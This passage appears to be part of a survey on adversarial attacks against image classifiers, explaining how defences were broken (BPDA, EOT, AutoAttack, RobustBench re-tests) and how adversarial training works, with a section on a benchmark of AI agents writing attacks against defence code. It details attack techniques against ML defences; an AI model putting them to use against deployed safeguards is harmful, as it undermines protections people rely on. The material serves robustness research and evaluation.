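A *shattered* gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes an operation that has no useful slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.25 before the network receives it. Values of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.37 all become 0.25, so a tiny change to the pixel normally has no effect. The slope of the rounding is zero almost everywhere, and there is no slope at the few points where the output jumps, such as 0.375. To find the slope of the loss for the original pixel, PGD multiplies the network's slope by the slope of the rounding. The result is zero, so PGD leaves the pixel unchanged, even though raising it from 0.37 to 0.38 would change the network's input from 0.25 to 0.5.

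*Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation* (BPDA) gets around this by treating the two halves of the calculation differently. In the forward pass, which computes the network's output, the attacker runs the defence exactly as built. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker replaces the unusable operation with a smooth one that gives similar results. Rounding changes each value only a little, so the simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. For a pixel with a value of 0.36, the attack proceeds as follows:

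1. Round the pixel to 0.25 and run the network on the rounded value.
2. Compute the slope of the loss at 0.25. Suppose it is 2.
3. Multiply by 1, the slope of the identity function, instead of by 0. The result is 2, so the pixel should go up.
4. Raise the pixel by 0.01, to 0.37. The network still receives 0.25, so the slope is still 2.
5. Raise the pixel again, to 0.38. The network now receives 0.5, and if its slope has stayed about the same, the loss has risen by 2 × 0.25, or 0.5.

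In symbols, if g is the rounding, f the network and x̂ the current image, the attack uses

∇ₓf(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓf(x) at g(x̂)

The attacker cannot push most pixels across a jump. With a budget of 0.031, a pixel that starts at 0.30 can rise only to 0.331, so the network still receives 0.25. But if pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 12% of them are close enough below a jump to cross it. Each crossing raises the network's input by 0.25, so the average increase over all pixels is 0.031, the same as the attacker could achieve without rounding. A slope of 1 is therefore right on average, though wrong for almost every individual pixel, and rounding offers little protection to a classifier that behaves roughly linearly.

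The attacker has to keep the real defence in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth replacement in both passes, the attack did not work against PixelDefend and was many times weaker against thermometer encoding. In the rounding example, such an attacker would compute the network's slope at 0.36, a value the network never receives, and would miss the real input's jump to 0.5.

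Rounding of this kind was one of the five input transformations in the re-test. The team defeated both rounding and JPEG compression by using the identity function in the backward pass. The other three transformations involve random choices. One crops and rescales the image, another drops pixels and fills the gaps smoothly, and the third rebuilds the image from patches of clean photographs. The team defeated the cropping defence with EOT, the averaging method that produced the 3D-printed turtle, and the other two with EOT and BPDA combined. Against the strongest of the five, every targeted attack succeeded at the smallest budget the defence's inventors had considered.

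Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones followed by zeros, like mercury filling a tube. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors wanted to break the near-linear behavior that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples. The attack they designed for such inputs left 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp in the backward pass. This attack left 1% accuracy at half the budget and 0% at the full budget.

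LID flags adversarial examples using the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours, measured inside the network. Its inventors had tried to evade it by adding an LID term to the attacker's loss, but never succeeded. The gradient of that term is misleading because it points towards or away from the image's current neighbours, which change as the attack alters the image. The re-test team instead ignored the detector and computed adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. At a budget of 0.015, the detector left 97% of them unflagged, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

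### Randomised defences

A *stochastic* gradient changes between calculations because the defence makes random choices each time it classifies an image. An attacker who follows the gradient for one set of choices may produce an image that doesn't fool the classifier under the next set. The attacker can overcome this with EOT, averaging over the defence's random choices instead of camera angles.

Random resizing and padding scales each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position on a black square of 331 pixels, which gives about 12,500 possible arrangements. When the defence's inventors attacked a small fixed set of arrangements, the defence kept 32.8% accuracy on the images that the network had originally classified correctly. They called an attack on a larger set "computationally impossible", but EOT needs only a random sample of arrangements at each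 step. Athalye and colleagues used it to reach the target label every time, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier erred in all ten trials.

SAP randomly sets some of the numbers inside the network to zero, keeping larger ones with a higher probability. Its inventors had tested it only with a single-step attack. The re-test team averaged ten gradients at each step of its attack, which appeared to reduce SAP's accuracy to 0%. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) later explained in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the team had rebuilt the defence incorrectly. SAP's inventors had averaged the network's answer over many random runs. The rebuilt version did not, and it had to zero out fewer numbers to remain accurate on clean images, which made it a weaker defence.

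Against the correct version, the original attack reached its target label less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps. Adversarial examples computed on the same network without SAP succeeded 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini therefore used BPDA, running the full defence in the forward pass but leaving the random zeroing out of the backward pass, which cut accuracy to 0.1%. The 2018 verdict on SAP was right, although the evidence given for it was wrong. The mistake came to light only because both teams had published their code. The erratum also warns that BPDA often makes an attack less effective if the attacker applies it carelessly, because it follows a deliberately incorrect gradient.

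### Long computations and a change of variables

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN try to clean an image before classifying it. PixelDefend uses a model of what ordinary photographs look like and searches for the most probable image close to the one it receives. Defense-GAN uses a generator network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture of a digit. It replaces the input with the closest picture the generator can make, which it finds by adjusting these numbers in many small steps from several random starting points.

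An attacker who computes the gradient through such a search has to multiply together the slopes of all its steps. A hundred slopes of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred slopes of 1.1 to about 14,000, so the gradient *vanishes* or *explodes* and the attacker cannot use it. The PixelDefend paper gave this problem and the amount of computation required as reasons why nobody could attack the whole system at once. Athalye and colleagues attacked the whole system with BPDA, which skips the search in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 9%.

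For Defense-GAN they tried a change of variables, or *reparameterisation*. Instead of adjusting pixel values, the attacker adjusts z and uses the picture G(z) as the altered image. A perfect cleaning step would leave this picture unchanged, since the generator can already make it. The attacker can therefore leave the search out of the calculation and minimise

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where x is the original digit, ℓ is a loss that is low when the classifier gives a wrong answer, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The gradient now passes through the generator only once. This attack always succeeded, in less than a minute per image. The changes it needed were on average 1.46 times as large as those needed against an undefended network, so even a perfect version of the defence would have bought only a little robustness.

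The change of variables explained why Defense-GAN's principle was unsound, but in 2018 it did not break the defence as built, because Defense-GAN does not clean images perfectly. Its search usually stops a short distance from the best match, which moves the altered image slightly and often restores the correct answer. The team used BPDA instead and defeated the defence on 45% of images.

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) closed this gap in a version revised in 2019. Its attack also searches over z, but adds random noise of a fixed length to G(z) and averages the loss over many draws. It therefore looks for images that the classifier still gets wrong after a small displacement like the one the imperfect search produces. At the same budget, Defense-GAN's accuracy fell from 55% to 3%. With its inventors' recommended settings, it fell to 5%.

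### How much the re-test proves

The SAP error is a reason to ask how far a single team's attacks can be trusted. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) independently reached similar conclusions, partly by a different method. Its main attack nudges all the pixel values up or down at random by a small fixed amount, then nudges them the opposite way, and estimates a direction from the difference in loss instead of computing a gradient. For the rounded pixel at 0.37, nudges of 0.01 give 0.36 and 0.38, which are rounded to 0.25 and 0.5, so the attack detects the jump that a gradient misses.

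This attack reduced accuracy to about 10% for PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 and to 0% for JPEG compression on ImageNet. Accuracy for random resizing fell to 1%, although for that defence Uesato and colleagues also averaged gradients. Adversarial training again held up, with 47% accuracy against a gradient attack and 51% against the gradient-free one. The gradient-free attack succeeded and the gradient attack failed on only 0.2% of images. If the trained network had merely hidden its gradients, the gradient-free attack should have done much better.

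These results show that the original tests were too weak, because the classifiers misclassified altered images that stayed within the limits set by the defences' inventors. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that only about a third of the defences in the 2018 re-test had previously faced an *adaptive attack*, one designed for the particular defence. Some of the inventors had considered a stronger attack but ruled it out as too computationally demanding or too hard to optimise. Athalye and colleagues argue that a limit on the attacker's computing time is not a meaningful defence. A network that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

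The results do not show that every defence must fail. Breaking a rounding or cleaning step is no evidence against a defence that works on another principle, and one defence in the re-test held. Seven out of nine is also not a failure rate for defences in general, because the sample came from a single conference in a single year and left out the two defences with proofs. The figure for adversarial training is only an upper bound. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, lowered the score of the model built by Mądry and colleagues from 47.04% to 44.04%, a small drop compared with the collapse of most of the other defences.

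### Five warning signs and their limits

Some of the original papers contained evidence that the attacks in them were not working. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is obfuscating its gradients. Each is a result that a properly working attack should not produce:

- **One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** An iterative attack can do everything that a one-step attack can and then correct its course. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
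- **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** A white-box attacker can use any black-box method and also has the gradient. If the extra information makes the attack worse, the gradient is misleading. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed this sign in its own paper, with 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another model.
- **Unlimited attacks do not always succeed.** An attacker with no budget can replace any picture with a different one. Carlini and colleagues point out that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn every image into the same grey square, on which no classifier can do better than guess. Yet an unlimited attack on Defense-GAN in the original paper had fooled the weakest version only 30% of the time.
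- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** Random changes rarely point in a harmful direction, so a working gradient attack should find an adversarial example long before 100,000 random guesses do.
- **A larger budget does not raise the success rate.** Every change within a small budget is also within a larger one, so the attacker can only gain.

Each sign is good evidence that an attack has gone wrong. Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that the signs might not cover every case, but researchers soon began to treat a defence that showed none of them as free of obfuscated gradients. Carlini and colleagues called their own longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete test.

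In *Parametric Noise Injection*, Rakin, He and Fan (2018) added random noise to a network's weights and let adversarial training set the amount. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 39.1% with adversarial training alone to 45.9%. It dropped to about 31% when the noise was switched off at test time, which raised the suspicion that the noise was hindering the attack instead of making the network more robust. The researchers reported that their defence passed all five signs, though for random sampling they gave an argument instead of running a test. They also increased PGD to 100 steps, reasoning that this would eventually defeat a defence that relied on noisy gradients, and the advantage remained. However, each step still followed the gradient for a single random draw of the noise.

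Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise. They then tested them with an attack that averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise at each step. At a budget of 4/255, adversarial training alone gave 50.9% accuracy under PGD. Adding noise to the weights appeared to raise this to 60.6%, but accuracy fell to 44.5% when the attack used averaged gradients, below that of the network without noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 combinations of network, budget and type of noise they tested with PGD.

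The counterexample is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues relied on the original paper for the claim that the defence passes the checklist. In that paper, Rakin and colleagues had run their checks on CIFAR-10, with smaller networks. The noisy networks were also slightly more accurate on unaltered images, at 82.0% compared with 78.1%, so the noise may have weakened the adversarial training as well as the attack. Even so, a defence could pass all five checks and still owe its apparent robustness to obfuscation. A noisy gradient points roughly the right way, so more steps and a larger budget still help the attacker, and white-box attacks still beat black-box ones. The checks can reveal an attack that has broken down, but they may miss one that works less well than it could.

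Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the list, but acknowledge that this would still miss some cases. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, instead built six automatic checks that monitor the attack's search for signs that it is failing.

Researchers still use the original signs as evidence of robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses them to argue that a new defence does not rely on obfuscated gradients. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, cites as evidence against obfuscation that transferred attacks are weak, but leaves a full adaptive test to future work.

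## Re-tests of defences since 2018

After the 2018 re-test, researchers began routinely testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by early 2020. Code had also become easier to get, and Tramèr and colleagues obtained it for all thirteen defences they chose to audit in 2020. They broke all thirteen, although nearly all had withstood adaptive attacks by their own inventors.

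The team broke all thirteen defences it tested, meaning that accuracy under attack fell well below the published figure, in most cases to that of the same model without the defence. This is not a failure rate for defences in general, because the team picked defences that each illustrated a different idea. However, it chose them before knowing the results and reported every case. The inventors of twelve defences accepted the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

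The audit needed no new techniques, and its attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Many researchers had tested their defence with an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without considering how their own would affect the attack.

### Two failures from the 2020 audit

An ordinary network layer sets only its negative numbers to zero. A defence called *k-Winners-Take-All* (k-WTA) keeps only the largest numbers in each layer, the top 10% in the version that the audit attacked, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which numbers are kept, so the network's output jumps. The inventors wanted these jumps because they make the gradient useless to an attacker. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the inventors reported a robust accuracy of 13.1% for k-WTA alone and 50.0% for k-WTA with adversarial training.

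The original tests of k-WTA used gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained copy of the network, which the defence's developers considered the strongest black-box attack. But transferred examples typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claimed accuracy of 50% or less. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of a tenth of a percent. Because the gradient at any point describes only the flat stretch around it, they estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each of 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and 0.16% with it. Adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%, so adding k-WTA had removed nearly all of the protection. This happened because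 the network had trained against too weak an attack, as with thermometer encoding in 2018.

*The Odds are Odd* proposed a detector based on the assumption that random noise changes a network's scores more for adversarial examples than for ordinary images. The detector measures the winning class's lead over each other class without noise, then subtracts the average lead when noise is added to the image. If the difference is large, it rejects the image. The paper reported that the detector caught 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

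Suppose an ordinary photograph has a lead of 6 without noise and 5 with noise, a difference of 1. An attack that makes the smallest change that works leaves the image just inside the wrong class, with a lead of perhaps 0.1. Noise often pushes it back out, so the average lead drops to −3, a difference of 3.1. PGD keeps raising the loss long after the image has crossed into the wrong class, so the lead might be 20 without noise and 12 with it, a difference of 8. Both altered images stand out because their differences are larger than the ordinary photograph's. The defence's inventors had tried an adaptive attack that combined PGD with EOT. The altered images withstood noise better, but the network was still far more confident about them than about ordinary photographs.

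Tramèr and his co-workers looked instead for altered images with ordinary scores. They picked an unaltered photograph from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂²

where z is the network's list of class scores, x′ the altered image and xₜ the chosen photograph. The altered images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them. A costlier version of the detector, with ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. When the team used EOT to match the scores under noise as well, the detector caught none, which is fewer than the ordinary images it rejects by mistake. The audit left open whether the detector would do better on an adversarially trained network, whose scores are harder to match.

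### A standard test without tuning

Tramèr and his co-workers concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A month later, in March 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, which automates as much of the job as it can. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to defeat:

1. APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, raises the usual training loss.
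2. APGD with a different loss aims at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that produces one of those nine labels, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
4. Square Attack, a black-box method, tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradient.

Ordinary PGD needs the user to choose a step size, and a poor choice can make a weak model look robust. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* describes APGD, which starts with steps of twice the budget and reviews its progress at set checkpoints. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. The only remaining choice is the number of steps,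 which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

The second loss deals with a problem of computer arithmetic. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 300, 100 and 0, and the first is correct. The standard formula gives each wrong class a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less, which ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual loss is then zero as well, and PGD stands still. Dividing all the scores by 100 gives 3, 1 and 0. The network's answers are the same as before, but the correct class now has a probability of 84% and PGD can move. A defence can therefore appear robust merely because its scores are large. The basic form of the new loss is

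−(z_y − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the score of the correct class and z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the highest, second-highest and third-highest scores, as long as the classifier is still right. In the example it equals −200/300 before the division and −2/3 after it, so the scale makes no difference.

Croce and Hein used the same settings, all fixed in advance, for every dataset and model. This works because one attack may succeed where another fails. The figures below are accuracies on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. Two of the defences have not been described earlier. One controls the position of the network's decision boundaries (level sets), and the other shapes its gradients during training (Jacobian regularisation).

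| Defence | No attack | APGD, usual loss | APGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-WTA | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

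If attacked using only the usual loss function, the level-set model would seem to lose almost no accuracy. FAB found no adversarial examples for k-WTA. On the adversarially trained model, the results of the three gradient attacks are within half a percentage point of each other, as expected if the gradient is not masked.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, most of them from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the original paper's figure was lower by 0.03 points, but its attack used far more computing time, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. AutoAttack was not adapted to any of these defences, so the developers could have found most of the errors themselves by running a fixed set of attacks.

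### RobustBench and its entry rules

A fixed program can still fail on a defence that it does not suit. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, dealt with this by restricting which models could enter their leaderboard:

- The gradient must not be zero almost everywhere. A model that rounds its inputs, for example, calls for BPDA, and someone has to choose the smooth stand-in by hand.
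- The model must give the same output every time it receives the same image. EOT often copes with randomness, but not always. Randomness also blurs the meaning of robust accuracy. One of the thirteen defences in the 2020 audit mislabelled unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could simply resubmit the same picture.
- The model must not run an optimisation loop while classifying, as Defense-GAN does, because computing the gradient through the loop is very difficult or very expensive.

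Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard. They preferred to score fewer defences reliably than to include them all with inflated scores, and promised to relax the rules once someone finds a dependable standard test for the excluded defences.

The rules exclude diffusion-based purification, an important kind of defence. It adds random noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove the noise in many small steps, which is meant to remove the attacker's change as well. The noise breaks the rule against randomness, and calculating the gradient through the long chain of steps takes a lot of computation, much as it does for PixelDefend. A high AutoAttack score for such a defence is weak evidence of robustness until someone has attacked the whole chain, including the noise.

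AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a model even when the model meets the rules. For k-WTA, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished. Such a drop is one of the 2018 warning signs, so Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one. Accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points. The maintainers of RobustBench describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary, and publish a "best known" robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack score.

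### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that needed no adversarial training and seemed to rival the best models that used it. They reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. The defence makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each and gives them all to one network. Small classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each score every class. A rule called CrossMax then rescales the scores and takes the third-highest score for each class across the layers, so an attacker who fools only one or two layers gains little.

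The defence also had a property that researchers associate with robust models. When an attacker started from a blank image and changed it without limit until the network classified it as a cat, the result had cat-like features. This suggested that the gradient was usable and that the network relied on features that people also use.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and checked the original attack in two ways. They plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, caused mostly by the defence's random choices. They also replaced the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the original attack found one in only 60% of cases. Both results were signs of gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients.

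The team then built up a stronger attack in stages, each of which includes the stages above it:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over random draws (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
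| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combined with a second attack based on APGD, this reduced robust accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from leaving CrossMax out of the attacker's calculation. The resulting adversarial examples still worked against the full defence, so CrossMax had mainly made adversarial examples harder to find.

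These figures come from only 100 test images per dataset, so they could be off by several percentage points, but not by fifty. More seriously, Zhang and colleagues could not test the versions with the highest published figures, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released those models or their training code. Those versions were larger, trained for longer and also used adversarial training. The cat-like pictures turned out to be poor evidence of robustness. Many robust models produce them, but so did this model and ME-Net, one of the defences that the 2020 audit broke.

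Like the 2018 attack on SAP, the re-test contained an error. In the first version of the report, each stage of the attack measured its changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change grew to as much as ten times the limit. Fort found the mistake. For the corrected version, the team saved the altered images to disk and used a separate program to check them against the originals. This simple precaution would catch most errors of this kind.

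### Additions to models that were already robust

MeanSparse adds an operation to the layers of a network after adversarial training. The operation replaces values inside the network that are close to their average with that average. The idea is that small deviations carry little information about the image but much of the attacker's change. Near the average, the operation's slope is zero, as it is for rounding, so the gradient omits part of the effect of changing the image. The slope is not zero everywhere, and the model was able to enter RobustBench.

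In all three cases below, the defence raised accuracy under AutoAttack, but re-tests with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gave lower figures. The table also includes a 2021 defence that added a neural ODE block, which is designed to make slightly different inputs settle at the same point. Its corrected figure came from computing adversarial examples on the original network and using them to attack the defended one.

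| Addition | Dataset | Original model | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked model | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 model | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In each case, the modified model's final RobustBench score is lower than the unmodified model's. These scores are all upper bounds, so a gap of 0.4 or 0.6 points does not prove that MeanSparse made a network less robust. But the reported gains have disappeared. A new component adds an obstacle for AutoAttack, so anyone who proposes one should first check whether adversarial examples for the original network still work on the modified one.

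Corrections of this size are rare on the leaderboard. Of the 98 robust models that RobustBench listed for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in April 2026, only four had a best known accuracy more than one percentage point below their AutoAttack score: the three in the table and k-WTA. The low number is encouraging for models that meet the rules, but it partly reflects how few people have attacked the other models individually. RobustBench depends on volunteers to submit stronger attacks.

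### AI agents as attackers

If language models could write adaptive attacks, the shortage of volunteers would matter less. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) tested whether they can. It gave AI agents the code of a defence and 1,000 images, and counted the defence as broken if the agent's altered images cut accuracy to less than half its original level. The test set had 51 defence implementations from research projects and 24 that experts had rewritten for a self-study course to make them easy to analyse.

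An agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 teaching versions, or 75%. Its headline success rate on the real code was 13%, but another count in the same paper gives nine of 51, or 17%. The best agent on the real code used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51, or 21%, but only 13 of the 24 teaching versions.

Most of the failures came before the attack itself. The best agent got 31 of the 51 real defences to process images in a usable form, and obtained a usable gradient for 22. A single-step attack worked on 13 and an iterative one on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version does not have. The 21% success rate therefore reflects the difficulty of working with old research code as much as the difficulty of defeating a defence.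 These results are for models from early 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

The team found 211 suitably varied papers that proposed a defence and had public code, but could get the code from only 46 of them to run after a few hours' work on each. Outdated libraries and missing instructions caused most of the problems. An outsider who wanted to check the published robustness of the other 165 defences would first have to repair or rebuild them.

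### Does poor evaluation explain slow progress?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a decade of research has made slow progress even on small pixel changes, which they call a "toy" problem, and that careless evaluation has often held it back. They mainly worry that language models will be even harder to test, but their account of image classifiers fits the record since 2018. Inventors of defences ran more and better attacks, but still published figures that were 10, 30 or 50 points too high. Until someone corrects such figures, other researchers cannot tell which ideas deserve more work.

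Largely the same people make this diagnosis and carry out the re-tests. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the 2018 re-test, the 2020 audit, the 2024 re-test, the agent benchmark and the position paper, and Florian Tramèr co-wrote all but the first. Readers do not have to trust their judgement, because anyone can run a defence on the altered images. Croce and Hein found the same pattern of inflated claims with a different method and a much larger sample.

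Adversarial training has held up better in re-tests. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model has stayed at 44.04% since AutoAttack came out, and later versions of the method have raised the best robust accuracy on RobustBench to 73.71%. These gains have survived the same tests that eliminated most of the gains reported for other defences. Not every variant has held up, since bilateral adversarial training fell from a published accuracy of 58.6% to 29.35% under AutoAttack.

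Poor evaluation is therefore only part of the explanation. It led researchers to spend years on ideas that did not work, and perhaps to overlook some good ones. But it does not explain why models trained with adversarial training, the most thoroughly tested defence, still fail on more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

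## Adversarial training: how it works and how far it has got

Before each update, adversarial training alters the training images to make the current network do as badly on them as possible, then trains the network on the altered images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with one-step attacks in 2014. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its present form in 2017 by using projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack.

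### One step of training

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is an image with the correct label y, δ is the change to the image, and E is the average over the training images. The inner part is the attack, which searches for the allowed change with the highest loss. The outer part is the training, which searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the loss inside the brackets became small for every training image, no allowed change to those images would fool the network.

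Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for it. One training step on CIFAR-10 runs as follows, with the attack settings of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run ten PGD steps of size 2/255 on each image, within the budget of 8/255.
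3. Hold the altered images fixed and compute the slope of the loss for every weight.
4. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Discard the altered images, because the next step needs new ones computed against the new weights.

Step 3 treats the altered image as a constant, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the attack has found the true maximum. If the attack is weak, the network only learns to resist weak attacks, as happened with thermometer encoding and k-WTA.

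Most of the computing in adversarial training goes into the attack. If one forward pass of a batch through the network counts as one unit, an ordinary training step takes about three units, one for the forward pass and two for computing the gradients of the weights. Each PGD step takes two units, so a ten-step attack adds 20. An adversarial training step therefore takes about 23 units, nearly eight times as many as an ordinary one.

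### TRADES and the two parts of robust error

A network can fail on an attacked image for two reasons. It may get the image wrong even without an attack, or it may get the original right but have a decision boundary so close that an allowed change crosses it. These cases do not overlap, so

robust error = clean error + boundary error

where boundary error is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but an attacker can push into a wrong class. The RobustBench record holder has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Its robust error of 26.3% therefore consists of 6.3% clean error and 20.0% boundary error. For Mądry and colleagues' model, with 87.14% and 44.04%, the parts are 12.9% and 43.1%. Both have roughly halved, and boundary error is still the larger.

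Hongyang Zhang and co-workers built this split into a training method called TRADES in 2019. Errors are counts and have no useful slope, so TRADES replaces each part with a smooth quantity and minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The first term is the usual loss on the unaltered image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another, so the second term penalises any change in the network's answer under attack, whether or not that answer was right.

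The weight β sets how much the second term counts. Suppose one network gives the correct class of an image 90% without an attack and 60% with one, while a more cautious network gives it 80% and 70%. With only two classes, the losses are:

| Network | Clean term | KL term | Total at β = 0.5 | Total at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% clean, 60% attacked | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.219 | 1.237 |
| 80% clean, 70% attacked | 0.223 | 0.026 | 0.236 | 0.352 |

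The more confident network has the lower loss at β = 0.5, and the steadier one has the lower loss at β = 5. A large β therefore reduces boundary error but may increase clean error. Bartoldson and colleagues used β = 5. They estimate that TRADES takes 27 units of computation per step, nine times as much as ordinary training, because it uses the network's output on both versions of each image.

### Robust overfitting

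During adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test images often peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Researchers call this *robust overfitting*. In ordinary training, by contrast, more passes through the data usually do little harm.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trace the fall in robust test accuracy to the training images that are hardest to learn. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network got them wrong during training, then tracked the hardest 10,000 and the easiest 10,000. At pass 100, the training program cut the size of its weight updates, a routine step that lets a network settle. Robust accuracy then began to climb on the hard images and fall rapidly on the test images, while on the easy images it did not change. In ordinary training, the same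 cut caused only a marginal drop in test accuracy. In adversarial training, the drop grew with the perturbation budget.

A linear two-class model shows why an attack makes hard images harder. Suppose an easy image has a score of 4, which gives the correct class a probability of 98%, and a hard image has a score of 0.5, which gives it 62%. An attack that lowers each score by 1 reduces these probabilities to 95% and 38%, so the model now misclassifies the hard image. Each image influences the training update roughly in proportion to how far its correct-class probability falls short of 100%, so the hard image dominates. If that image is unusual or has a doubtful label, the network can fit it only by memorising it.

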